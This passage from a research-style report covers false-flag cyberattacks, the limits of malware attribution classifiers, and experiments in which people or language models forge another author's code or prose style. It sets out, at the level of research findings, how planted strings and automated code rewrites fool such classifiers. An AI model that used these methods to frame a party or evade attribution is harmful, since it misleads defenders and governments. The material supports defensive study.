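The most expensive cyberattack in British history may belong in the same category, but the evidence is disputed. In autumn 2025 hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for almost five weeks, costing the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. A loose collective of criminals called Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed responsibility. In June 2026 the New York Times, citing people close to the investigation, reported that Russian hackers were responsible and that Microsoft, which had been tracking the hackers, had alerted the carmaker.

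The report did not directly tie the attack to the Russian government. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division who now works at the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, goes further. In *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026), she cites the attack's timing just before the launch of new vehicles, the unusually sophisticated ransomware and the lack of a ransom demand. She argues that by posing as criminals, the attackers created enough doubt to limit the political response. Pete Chronis, a former security chief at Paramount, also thinks the missing demand points to sabotage.

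The missing ransom demand is weaker evidence than they suggest. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the New York Times story, says that the hackers told the company not to involve the authorities and promised to get in touch within 72 hours. The company called the police anyway. Ashish Shrestha, its security chief at the time, told Infosecurity Magazine that his team never contacted the attackers. An ordinary criminal gang might also have decided not to ask for money once the police were involved.

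The collective's claim may not have been a cover for the Russians either. According to the New York Times, a Jordanian hacker known as Rey had separately broken into part of the company's network. The journalist Brian Krebs had identified Rey in November 2025 as one of the people running Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters. The group could therefore have had real access and taken credit for damage somebody else caused, with no arrangement between the two.

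Press reports had seemed to support the claim by saying that the hackers got in by impersonating staff on the telephone, a known habit of Scattered Spider, one of the groups the collective is named after. Shrestha later said that the attack involved no such trick. The Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Россию подозревают в масштабной кибератаке на Jaguar Land Rover* (2026) reported that the British government had still not named a culprit by 25 October 2026.

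### Iranian attacks that looked Russian

On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers changed refrigeration settings at about 700 French food shops, spoiling the stock and, according to the French authorities, causing at least 15 fires. Early in November, similar attacks hit businesses in at least eleven European countries.

Two pro-Russian hacktivist groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, then claimed credit. Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, reconstructed the order of events from Telegram posts. At 11:00 Moscow time on 3 November, a channel called Cyber Pulse wrote that the technique and targets resembled earlier attacks by Z-Pentest. Until then neither group had mentioned the two makes of equipment involved. That afternoon NoName057(16) claimed an attack on the website of one of the manufacturers, and at 19:40 it posted an AI-generated video taking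 credit for hacking the refrigeration equipment. The video offered no evidence, and its file name was a Russian word that Shakirov translates as "bullshit". The next morning the group reposted the Cyber Pulse message.

Someone had compared the attacks with a known group's habits, and the group used the result to claim the attacks as its own. A reader who saw the comparison and the claim separately might have thought that each confirmed the other. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) adds that the details in the video were already public, so the groups had not shown that they knew anything only the attackers could know.

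On 9 November France blamed the fridge cyberattacks on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires* (Martin, 2026) lists the published evidence as text in Farsi, tools, and servers that the unit had used to scout other industrial equipment. Iran denied responsibility (McLaughlin and Rosman, 2026, *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France*). The cybersecurity newsletter writer Uren (2026, *Iranian Hacks With Russian Characteristics*) was surprised because the attacks "felt very Russian".

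Farsi text, tools and servers are what a careful imitator would borrow, and Turla had borrowed Iranian tools and servers before. However, France's intelligence services helped to write the report and probably know more than they published. According to DomainTools Investigations, outsiders have not verified the French accusation or the Russian-aligned claims. It considers the attack trivial because the equipment was reachable from the internet and still had its default settings, so almost anybody could have done it.

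Romania's national cybersecurity director said he did not suspect a state. This may not contradict France's attribution, because Uren stresses that France attributed only the October attacks, and Romania reported its incidents in November. Iranians could have carried out the first wave and copycats the second. None of the published evidence suggests that the Iranians were trying to look Russian. Observers saw the resemblance, and two Russian-aligned groups took advantage of it.

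### A drill mistaken for a campaign

An analyst can also attribute an attack to someone when no attack took place. In September 2025 Seqrite Labs, the research arm of an Indian security company, reported that a new group had been targeting Kazakhstan's energy sector since April. Seqrite named the group Noisy Bear and thought it was probably Russian, partly because its scripts contained Russian-language comments and it used a hosting company under US sanctions. The emails described in the report appeared to come from an employee in the finance department of KazMunayGas, the state oil and gas company.

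KazMunayGas replied within days that it had sent the emails itself in May to test whether its staff would fall for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malware. This explanation fits the evidence, because a convincing test has to look like a real attack, and many people in Kazakhstan work in Russian, so Russian comments are a poor reason to suspect Moscow. The company's statement is not proof, however, since a company that has been hacked may prefer to call the incident a drill.

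### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Olympic Destroyer. For the cases in its last three rows, the public evidence does not establish that the attackers meant to frame anyone.

| Case | What the attackers borrowed | First suspect | What exposed the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on US banks, 2012 | Name of Hamas's armed wing; Arabic comments | Hamas supporters | Farsi among the Arabic, and other intelligence | Charges in 2016 |
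| TV5Monde, 2015 | Supposed link to the Islamic State | Islamist hackers | Servers shared with APT28; French investigation | Two months in the press; ten years for a formal French statement |
| Guccifer 2.0, 2016 | Identity of a lone Romanian hacker | Russia, correctly, a day before the persona appeared | Poor Romanian; Russian traces in documents; US investigation | Days for the first doubts; two years for charges |
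| Lazarus malware, reported 2017 | Russian comments | Russian-speaking hackers | Mistakes in the Russian | Soon after analysts read the comments |
| Turla and OilRig, exposed 2019 | Working Iranian tools and servers | Iran by the traces; Turla in Britain's first advisories | Joint British and US investigation | Two years |
| GamaCopy, reported 2025 | Gamaredon's methods, though perhaps by coincidence | Gamaredon by the methods | Russian targets and documents; similarities with Core Werewolf | Over three years, if it is the same group as Core Werewolf |
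| MuddyWater, 2026 | Ransom notes, negotiations and leak-site entry of Chaos | Chaos | NCC Group's analysis | Reported in June 2026; start date not given |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 (contested) | Possibly the appearance of a criminal attack | Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters | Microsoft's tracking, according to the New York Times | About nine months; no official culprit yet |
| French refrigeration attacks, 2026 (contested) | Nothing, on present evidence | Pro-Russian hacktivists | Order of the Telegram posts; French investigation | Four weeks |
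| Noisy Bear, 2025 (no deceit) | Ordinary phishing methods, for a staff test | A presumed Russian group | Statement by KazMunayGas | Four months after the emails; days after the report |

### Doubt may be enough

Most of these deceptions seem to have failed if they were meant to fool everyone permanently. But Robert Dannenberg, who ran the CIA's Central Eurasia Division, told The Cipher Brief that they are generally meant to confuse the public. Even when a government's intelligence services have identified the attacker, the government still has to persuade voters and allies, often without revealing how it knows. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, in a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, credit agencies such as the NSA with "the gift to attribute without being believed".

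Delaying identification can be just as useful to the attacker. A company that spends its first week preparing to negotiate with criminals has lost that week, even if it identifies the spies in the second. Sanctions imposed years later come after anger in the victim country has faded and sometimes after its government has changed.

Maurer suggests that a state might stage an attack that only a few capable governments can trace, to warn one of them while leaving everyone else confused. Such an attack would have to stay small to avoid attention.

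These explanations are plausible but hard to disprove. If attackers may use a false flag only to create doubt, almost any exposed deception can count as a success. Evidence of what attackers intended is rare. The indictment over Guccifer 2.0 comes close because it describes officers preparing the persona's text, but it does not show whom they expected to convince. It is sounder to judge false flags by effects that can be measured, such as how long the victim or its government took to respond.

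### What the record leaves out

The Cipher Brief points out that any list like the one above will miss the false flags that succeeded in framing somebody, because they appear in the record as ordinary attacks by the group that took the blame.

Nobody can calculate a success rate from the known cases, because nobody knows how many false flags remain undetected. If *E* is the number of exposed false flags and *U* the number undetected, the share that succeed is *U* / (*E* + *U*). The first seven rows of the table and Olympic Destroyer give eight exposed cases, counting the doubtful ones. The success rate is then zero if there are no undetected cases, 50 per cent if there are eight, and 90 per cent if there are 72. The public record fits all three equally well, and adding more exposed cases would not help to choose between them.

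The times in the table have the same flaw. A false flag that began in 2015 and will take twenty years to expose cannot be in the table yet, so the average delay among exposed cases understates how long false flags last.

Whether a false flag is exposed also depends on who investigates. Maurer expected most to remain unrecognised for years, except those that attracted the full attention of a major state able to combine intercepted communications with human sources. The attacks on TV5Monde, the Democratic National Committee and the Olympics attracted that attention, but an attack on a hospital or a small supplier is unlikely to. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Cipher Brief that there were surprisingly few known false flags and that they often led back to Russia. Russia may use them more than others do, or its false flags may be exposed more often because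 most of the agencies and companies that publish such findings are Western and watch Russia closely.

The same bias would hide Western false flags. In 2017 WikiLeaks published documents that it said came from the CIA, and alleged that a unit called Umbrage collected other hackers' tools so it could imitate them. The Cipher Brief considered the allegation weak, since reusing tools also saves time and money. Nobody has confirmed such an operation.

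Undetected false flags distort the profiles of the imitated groups as well as the statistics. Analysts add each attack to the file of the group they blame for it, so the forger's tools, servers and habits become part of that group's recorded profile. The forger's next attack may then match that profile more closely, even if the forger works in its own style.

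## Classifiers trained to recognise one attacker

Analysts build a group's profile by hand from cases they have already attributed to it. Researchers can also train a program on those cases to find what the group's files or habits have in common. The resulting actor-specific classifier is fast, and its designers can measure how often it is wrong, but almost all of these measurements involve attackers who were not trying to imitate the group.

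### Building a classifier

Suppose the electricity company from the earlier example wants a classifier for group A's malware. Its engineers would proceed in five steps.

1. They collect malware that analysts have already attributed. A's files become positive examples, labelled 1, and other groups' files become negative examples, labelled 0.
2. They describe each file in numbers, called features. Static tools read the file without running it and record, for example, its text strings. Dynamic tools run it on an isolated machine and record what it does.
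3. They set some files aside for testing, often one in five.
4. They run a learning algorithm on the rest. It looks for combinations of features that are common among the positives and rare among the negatives, and produces a formula that gives any file a score, say from 0 to 1.
5. They choose a threshold. The classifier accepts a file as A's if its score is above that number.

The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, because the algorithm learns only what separates A from the other groups in the collection. If A is the only group that uses an unusual programming language, the classifier may use the language to identify A. It will then mistake a newcomer who uses the same language for A.

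### Precision, recall and coverage

Suppose the test set has 100 files, 20 of them from A. The classifier accepts 16 files, and 15 of those are A's. Its precision, the share of accepted files that are A's, is 15/16, or 94 per cent. Its recall, the share of A's files that it accepts, is 15/20, or 75 per cent.

The engineers then raise the threshold, and the classifier accepts only 10 files, all of them A's. Precision rises to 100 per cent and recall falls to 50. Researchers often combine the two into one figure, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this example, F1 drops from 0.83 to 0.67.

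For a system that can abstain, coverage is the share of files it attributes to a group, whether or not the attributions are correct. If the company adds classifiers for groups C and D, and the three classifiers together attribute 70 of the 100 files, coverage is 70 per cent.

### Twelve groups, two classifiers each

In *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, Williams, Sobey and Karafili used a public collection of 3,594 malware files from 12 groups. The number of files per group ranged from 32 for APT19 to 961 for Gorgon Group, which MITRE describes as probably based in Pakistan. They tried several kinds of static features and got the best results from numerical summaries of the text strings in each file.

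They trained two classifiers for each group, one tuned for F1 and the other for precision, even if that lowered recall. They then ranked the classifiers by their performance in training and the number of files used to train them, and applied them to each test file in that order. The file gets the label of the first classifier that accepts it, or no label if none does. They rejected the simpler design of running every classifier and taking the highest score, because scores from separately trained classifiers are not comparable, so a poor classifier that scores everything highly could override a reliable one.

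For comparison they trained an ordinary classifier that assigned every file to one of the 12 groups. It reached 91 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall. The precision-tuned classifiers, applied in sequence, attributed 79 per cent of the files, with 98 per cent precision. They made 87 per cent fewer wrong attributions than the ordinary classifier, and 14 per cent fewer correct ones. A mixed system, which applied the precision-tuned classifiers first and the F1-tuned ones afterwards, attributed 92 per cent of the files. It made 52 per cent fewer wrong attributions than the ordinary classifier and only 3 per cent fewer correct ones.

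The results varied widely from group to group. The table gives the figures for the precision-tuned classifiers. Its last column comes from a second test, in which the researchers removed one group at a time from the training data.

| Group | Files in collection | Precision | Recall | Abstention on the group's files when it was left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation Group | 395 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
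| Energetic Bear | 132 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| APT30 | 164 | 94% | 88% | 94% |
| Winnti | 387 | 100% | 86% | 94% |
| Gorgon Group | 961 | 99% | 84% | 53% |
| APT1 | 405 | 100% | 78% | 94% |
| APT21 | 106 | 100% | 77% | 82% |
| APT19 | 32 | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| APT29 | 281 | 90% | 67% | 91% |
| Dark Hotel | 273 | 97% | 65% | 85% |
| APT10 | 244 | 96% | 55% | 92% |
| APT28 | 214 | 100% | 40% | 74% |

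The APT28 classifier was right about every file it accepted, but it missed 60 per cent of APT28's malware. A defender therefore learns very little from a rejection about whether APT28 made the file. The test set held about 43 APT28 files, so the perfect precision rests on about 17 correct answers. For APT19 it rests on about five.

### Files from unknown groups

Of the 17 earlier approaches that the study compares with its own, only one had been tested on files from groups outside its training data. In the leave-one-out test, the ordinary classifier had to assign every unseen file to the wrong group, and its average precision fell from 91 to 78 per cent. The precision-tuned system abstained on an average of 88 per cent of the unseen files, and the mixed system on 45 per cent. When Equation Group was left out, the mixed system abstained on none of that group's files.

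The system did worst on Gorgon Group. When the researchers left the group out of training, even the precision-tuned system attributed 47 per cent of its files to other groups, many of them to APT28. The APT28 classifier had made no mistakes earlier, presumably because its negative training examples had included Gorgon Group's files. A defender who trusted the APT28 attributions would have suspected Russia instead of Pakistan.

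For the largest test, the researchers merged their collection with another, bringing the total to 72 groups. They trained the system on the 12 groups with the most files. The other 60 groups supplied 87 per cent of the test files, and the system abstained on 94 per cent of those. It attributed 70 per cent of the files from known groups, and its reported precision was 92 per cent. Gorgon Group was one of the 12 known groups this time, so the confusion with APT28 could not recur in the same form.

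Although the study reports 92 per cent precision, its counts imply that at least a third of the names the system gave were wrong. The system wrongly named about 337 of the 5,615 files from unknown groups (6 per cent), and it named about 633 of the 904 files from known groups. The study's figure is higher because it calculates precision separately for each group and then averages the results, giving larger groups more weight. If most of the wrong names fell on one or two small groups, they would hardly change the average. The study also reports 95 per cent accuracy on the files that the system classified, which seems to fit the counts only if correct abstentions count as successes.

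The share of wrong names also depends on how many unknown files the system receives. With 904 unknown files instead of 5,615, the same system would give about 54 wrong names, or 8 per cent of all the names it gave. A company cannot know in advance how many unknown files it will receive.

### Why abstention does not stop an imitator

The 60 unknown groups made their files for their own purposes, so any resemblance to APT28's files was accidental. The test measures how often those files happened to fall inside the region that a classifier accepts. An imitator would aim for that region, so the 94 per cent average across the unknown groups does not estimate how often the system would abstain on a deliberate copy. The study reports no test on files made to resemble another group's.

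A higher threshold would catch fewer of the real group's files, and the APT28 classifier already misses most of them. The best features in the study came from text strings, which are easy to plant. These results don't show how many planted strings it would take to change a file's score. Finding out would require experiments on deliberate copying.

Some deceptions would succeed even against a perfect classifier. When Turla used OilRig's tools, a classifier that correctly identified the tools as OilRig's would still have attributed the attack to the wrong group.

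### Classifying behaviour instead of files

Several researchers have built classifiers on TTPs instead, partly because malware passes between groups and they expect working methods to be harder to fake. *Chasing the Shadows* (2024), by Rani, Saha and colleagues, presents CAPTAIN, which extracts ATT&CK techniques from published reports and arranges them in the order in which an attack normally unfolds. It compares the sequence from a new attack with 580 sequences from past attacks by 11 groups. It ranked the correct group first about 61 per cent of the time, and in its top two about 70 per cent of the time.

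Many groups do not have distinctive methods. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, looked for behaviour that only one group had used. In ATT&CK, 52 of 152 groups had at least one technique of their own, while 79 shared the technique of tricking someone into opening a malicious file. Software was more distinctive in ATT&CK, where 73 per cent of groups used a program that no other group did, but in Malpedia, a larger catalogue with 800 groups, the figure was 24 per cent. Even after the researchers combined techniques, software and exploited vulnerabilities from both catalogues, 64 per cent of groups had nothing unique. A behaviour can also stop being unique when a new report describes another group using it.

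Classifying attackers by TTPs may still work, because a combination of common techniques can be unusual. But an imitator can copy the combination by using the same ordinary techniques, each of which takes little effort.

Other systems draw on more kinds of evidence. *APT-MMF* (Xiao, Lang and colleagues, 2024) links attack reports to the addresses, files and techniques they mention and trains a classifier on the resulting network. It reached an F1 of 0.83 when every report counted equally and 0.71 when every group did, which suggests that it did worse on groups with few reports. In presenting CAPTAIN, Rani and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on the wording of reports may measure how similar two reports are rather than how similar two attackers are.

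Someone also has to turn the evidence into a list of techniques, and any errors made at this step pass into the classifier. Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025), in *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models*, used GPT-4 for this. Its lists differed considerably from MITRE's, though a classifier trained on them still beat the baseline. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), three language models identified techniques from records of malware behaviour with an F1 of 0.71. They found at most 461 of 1,472 labelled indicators, such as malicious addresses.

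### Language models as analysts

A language model can also name the attacker directly. *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 published threat reports. GPT-5 rewrote each report as a list of behaviours without the group's name, and people checked the lists for leaks. GPT-5 named the right group in 39 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 31 per cent. The lists could still include the names of malware families, so a model might get the answer by remembering which group was known to use them. It would then name the same group if an imitator used that malware.

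Scores on such tests vary widely. *CyLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 40 per cent for naming the actor, while a much smaller model built for threat intelligence scored 84 per cent. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, report 89 per cent for GPT-5 on a similar task. An audit by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, helps to explain the spread. It tested ten models on two pairs of similar tasks, each pair drawn from AthenaBench and an older benchmark, and the models ranked quite differently on the two versions of a task. The main reason was that the benchmarks scored partly correct answers and aliases differently. A marking scheme that does not treat Fancy Bear and APT28 as the same group, for example, will mark a correct answer wrong if it uses the other name.

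Meng and colleagues also scored 15 models on detecting false flags. GPT-5 did best, with an F1 of 0.68, and the weakest model reached 0.29. If GPT-5's precision and recall were about equal, it missed about a third of the false flags, and about a third of its warnings were wrong. The researchers traced some attribution errors to models that treated widely available tools as belonging to one group, and others to indicators that attackers had deliberately reused. *AURA* (2025), which describes a system of cooperating language models, anticipated such errors and also gave credit when the correct group was ranked second.

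*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 350 full-length reports. The models only had to identify which group a report was about, and they still got 11 to 13 per cent wrong. When the researchers asked each question ten times, the overall scores for identifying the group barely changed, and the largest variation on any task was about six percentage points. This is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, but answers on individual reports can change even when the overall score is stable.

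The results on confidence were worse. GPT-4o was the only model whose internal probabilities the researchers could obtain. When it named a group, its confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 16 percentage points, and extra training on examples widened the gap to 25. The paper concludes that the models are overconfident. A rule such as "accept any answer above 90 per cent" would therefore let through more errors than the threshold implies. Newer models may do better, but a defender would have to measure that before using their confidence to decide when to abstain.

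Readers also cannot always check the reasoning. In *APTInvestBench* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues had eleven language models investigate reconstructed attacks by searching system logs. On average, the models found enough evidence for 44 per cent of the attack actions that the logs could have revealed, but the records they cited in their reports supported only 25 per cent.

### Learning from earlier verdicts

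Classifiers trained on files or TTPs take their labels from earlier attributions, and benchmarks for language models take their answers from the same source. Rani and colleagues' survey lists less human error and bias among the benefits of automation. That may be true of how a program applies what it has learned, but the labels are analysts' own judgements. For example, a classifier trained in 2018 on Britain's published advisories would have reproduced their mistake about Neuron and attributed Iranian attacks to Turla with high scores.

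An ordinary test would not reveal wrong labels in the training files. Engineers take the test files from the same collection, so the same wrong labels appear there, and the test counts a classifier's answer as correct when it repeats the analysts' mistake. A successful false flag has the same effect, and may even raise the classifier's measured precision, because investigators file the forged sample under the group it was meant to frame.

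Comparing collections offers limited protection against wrong labels. When Williams, Sobey and Karafili merged their two collections, they found 514 files in both, and the labels agreed for 99 per cent of them. This agreement rules out many clerical errors, but it is much weaker evidence that the attributions are right, because both collections may have taken them from the same published reports.

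## Experiments in which attackers copy someone else's style

Williams, Sobey and Karafili measured how often one group's malware happened to resemble another's. Other teams have tested attackers who try to imitate a chosen programmer, a chosen writer or an ordinary computer user.

Much of this work uses entries to Google Code Jam, a programming contest in which many people solved the same problems on their own. Researchers know who wrote each program, and solutions to the same problem differ mainly in their authors' habits, such as choosing a "while" loop over a "for" loop or favouring certain variable names and library functions. A classifier can learn these habits well enough to pick the right author from hundreds.

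### Forging code by hand

Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018), in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, recruited 28 programmers who knew C or C++ but had no training in forgery. Each studied solutions by two contestants, then edited a program by one of them to look like the other's work without changing what the program did. An attempt succeeded if a classifier named the intended victim as the author. At first the forgers knew nothing about the classifier, and 61 per cent of attempts succeeded. They could then check their work against the classifier and keep editing, which raised the figure to 70 per cent. In 80 per cent of the final attempts the classifier failed to name the real author, so some forgeries hid the author without framing the victim.

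The forgers made shallow changes. Nearly all of them renamed variables, and most copied whole lines from the victim's other programs, but hardly any changed the algorithm.

The researchers then asked 21 other programmers to judge who had written each program. The judges accepted 57 per cent of the forgeries as the victim's work before learning that some programs might be forged, and 24 per cent afterwards. But they also became suspicious of genuine programs, and their accuracy on those fell from 93 to 76 per cent. The electricity company's allies hesitated for the same reason once they knew that group B had forged group A's traces.

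### One target or any other

Compiled programs are harder to alter than source code, because changing a single bit can stop one from working. In *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, Meng, Miller and Jha (2018) nevertheless automated the changes needed to mislead a classifier that identifies a program's author. Their attacker had complete knowledge of the classifier, and the altered program still had to run and do the same job. For each program, they tried once to hide the author and then tried to imitate every other candidate. Hiding succeeded 96 per cent of the time and imitation 46 per cent.

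Both figures are averages over five group sizes that the researchers chose, and the results differ a great deal between sizes. The last column of the table gives the success rate an imitator would have if the classifier always picked a wrong name at random.

| Candidate authors | Classifier's accuracy before the attack | Hiding succeeded | Imitation succeeded | Imitation by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
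| 5 | 100% | 88% | 88% | 25% |
| 15 | 100% | 93% | 51% | 7% |
| 30 | 89% | 98% | 47% | 3% |
| 50 | 86% | 100% | 31% | 2% |
| 100 | 82% | 100% | 14% | 1% |

A classifier of this kind in effect divides all possible programs into regions, one for each of *K* candidate authors. An attacker who wants to hide can move a program into any of the *K* − 1 regions that belong to other authors, but an imitator has to move it into one particular region. Each extra candidate adds a region where hiding succeeds and imitation fails.

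The imitator's program must also work. In about two-thirds of the failed imitations, the search found no combination of features that would both fool the classifier and belong to a real program. The rest failed because the researchers had no way to change a program's control flow, the order in which it carries out its steps.

In Simko and colleagues' study, successful imitation rose from 67 per cent with five candidates to 73 per cent with 50, which seems to be the opposite trend. However, the percentages fit a total of about 30 attempts, so the rise amounts to two forgeries. The victims were also the same five people each time.

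The same reasoning applies to an actor-specific classifier, which has only two regions, "group A" and "not group A". Adding negative examples that resemble A's files shrinks the "group A" region. This makes it easier for A to escape detection, as does requiring more signs in the electricity company's alarm.

### Forging source code automatically

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, attacked two classifiers trained on programs by 204 contestants. Each classifier identified the author correctly about 90 per cent of the time. The attacker did not know how the classifiers worked but could submit a program and see the score for every author. The attack made small rewrites, such as replacing one type of loop with another, and used the scores to decide which to try next. The rewritten program had to give the same output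 on the contest's test data and still look like something a person would write. The attack left the layout unchanged, because anyone can change it with formatting software.

Attempts to hide who wrote a program succeeded 99 per cent of the time. To test imitation, the researchers took 20 of the programmers and tried to pass off each one's code as the work of each of the other 19, which made 380 pairs. With two sample files by the victim, the attacker fooled the two classifiers in 77 and 81 per cent of attempts. Without samples, the figures were 71 and 69 per cent. The programs averaged 74 lines, and in most cases the attack changed no more than ten. Fifteen people who tried to tell altered programs from originals were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

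In a harder test, the attacker could not see the classifier's scores and had to train a substitute on other programs by the same authors. The forgeries fooled the real classifier 52 per cent of the time. Keeping a classifier secret therefore makes imitation harder, but an attacker who can collect similar training data can still sometimes succeed.

These rates are far above the 14 per cent that Meng and colleagues reached with 100 candidates, although Quiring's classifiers had twice as many to choose from. The number of candidates affects the odds within one experiment, but the gap between these two is probably because source code gives a forger more to change. Meng's attack on compiled programs could alter only certain features, while Quiring's could change loops, declarations, names and library calls.

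In *RoPGen*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended the tests to code written outside contests. They used two collections from Google Code Jam and two from GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects, with 40 to 204 authors in each. They ran Quiring's search with a limit of three rewrites per program, and a new attack that never consults the classifier. The new attack extracts the victim's habits from two files and rewrites the program to match them. On one collection, this takes about 1.5 seconds, compared with 40 minutes for the search.

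Imitation succeeded in 9.4 to 74.6 per cent of cases, depending on the attack, the collection and the classifier. Against one classifier, the search succeeded 6 per cent of the time when limited to one rewrite, 22 per cent when limited to three and 39 per cent when limited to five. On average, hiding succeeded about 37 percentage points more often than imitation.

### Training a classifier on forgeries

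Li and colleagues also tried to make the classifiers harder to fool. They added copies of the training programs rewritten in other authors' styles, and copies with small changes of style that kept the original author's label. They then trained parts of the network separately on the slightly altered copies, so it would not depend on a few easily changed habits. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates for each type of attack before and after this hardening.

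| Attack | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation from two sample files | 17.7–74.6% | 0.3–18.0% |
| Imitation by guided search | 9.4–22.2% | 1.8–19.4% |
| Hiding by changing habits | 42.7–95.0% | 4.2–35.0% |
| Hiding by guided search | 15.7–87.7% | 9.0–60.0% |

Hardening worked best against attacks that use the same kinds of rewrites as the training. It worked less well against the guided search, which tests its forgeries on the target classifier and can look for remaining weaknesses. On the 204 contestants, one classifier's vulnerability to imitation by search fell only from 22.2 to 19.4 per cent. These tests also allowed only three rewrites. An attacker who made more would probably do better, as the earlier increase from three to five suggests.

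Hardening made one classifier slightly more accurate on honest programs, but it reduced the other's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on average, and from 85 to 68 per cent on the 204 contestants. It also increased the time needed to train the second classifier on that collection from one minute to about 98.

Another approach is to make the classifier rely on more kinds of evidence. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) trained seven language models built for code to recognise 463 developers, then attacked them with rewrites that didn't change what each program did. Six of the seven resisted better than an older classifier, which the attacks fooled 42 per cent of the time. Models that spread their attention over many kinds of feature were generally harder to fool, because each rewrite changed only a few of those features.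 The attacks aimed to make the models name any wrong author rather than a particular one, so the study is better evidence about hiding than about imitation.

A defender could also choose features that are hard to change. Quiring and colleagues recommend moving away from syntax and control flow that compilers routinely rearrange. Simko's forgers didn't change the algorithm, so a classifier that examined it might have caught them. But they edited by hand in one session. Current AI coding tools can restructure a whole program on request, so features that were hard to forge in 2018 may now be easy to forge. None of these experiments tested this.

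### Language models as forgers of prose

Published tests of language models imitating a chosen person have mostly used prose. Criminals have long forged prose by hand. After Jamie Starbuck murdered his wife, Debbie, he wrote emails to her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semi-colons, so he copied the habit. Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, describe how forensic linguists caught him by noticing that Debbie used semi-colons for a different grammatical purpose.

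Amateurs can do better against a classifier, at least when the style they copy is distinctive. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes a 2009 experiment in which online workers read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and then described their own day in his style. Two classifiers attributed about half of these descriptions to McCarthy.

*Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether small, freely available language models could fool a verifier, a program that decides whether two texts have the same author. An actor-specific classifier answers a similar yes-or-no question. The models had to rewrite a text without changing its meaning, which the researchers checked with automatic measures of similarity. Attempts to hide an author succeeded up to 83 per cent of the time on fan fiction and up to 92 per cent on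 celebrities' tweets.

The researchers chose the five most prolific fan fiction authors and tried to make other people's stories pass as the work of each one. Their headline figure of 78 per cent is close to the best result for any single author, while the two main models averaged 50 and 55 per cent. For four of the five authors, the models did better with three sample stories than with all the stories available. The automatic checks on meaning were loose. In one published example, a plain third-person account of a man getting knocked down became a first-person outburst full of slang.

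Zeng and Nini got a very different result. They asked GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, to rewrite texts in the style of people whose emails, text messages or tweets it had seen. They tried four prompting methods, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and voted on them. Six verifiers assessed whether the evidence favoured the supposed author or somebody else. The verifiers mostly rejected the forgeries, and more elaborate prompts did not consistently help. Some verifiers rejected the forgeries more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people.

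Newer models still mostly fail to imitate individual writers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models on 100 writers of Amazon reviews, chosen for their very consistent styles. Each model was given three reviews by a writer and asked for a new one about a different type of product. A forgery succeeded if it was at least as close to the writer's reviews as two texts by one person usually are. Across 2,400 forgeries, five of the models succeeded between 0 and 2.5 per cent of the time, while the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time.

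Gemini had mostly copied. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that also appeared in the samples, compared with 58 such matches between two sets of reviews by the same people. When a second prompt told the models not to copy, Gemini still reproduced 690 sentences. A check for repeated sentences would have caught many of these forgeries, but a verifier that measured only style accepted them. Simko's forgers had also copied the victim's lines, and the makers of Olympic Destroyer copied a whole block of data. Reusing the victim's material seems to be easier than learning to write like the victim.

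The gap between these studies has several possible causes. Alperin and colleagues attacked one verifier and used short passages of fiction, which may leave more room for imitation than a text message. Zeng and Nini note that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the human writers, who tend to repeat themselves, and some verifiers may have been reacting to this machine-like quality. Gupta and Ishihara scored their forgeries with a version of one of the same verifiers, so this reaction may partly explain their low figures.

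If so, these verifiers rejected the forgeries partly because they sounded machine-written, rather than because they failed to sound like the victim. This protection would disappear if the victim also wrote with a language model, since the genuine samples would then sound machine-written too. The attackers in both studies also prompted a model and submitted the result without feedback, whereas Quiring's attack could use a score to try again. The studies are good evidence that casual forgery usually fails, but they do not show how well a patient forger would do.

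Gupta and Ishihara also found that the models imitated consistent writers more successfully, while a distinctive style made no reliable difference. If the same is true of hackers, a group with consistent habits would be easier to recognise and also easier to impersonate.

### Passing for a normal user

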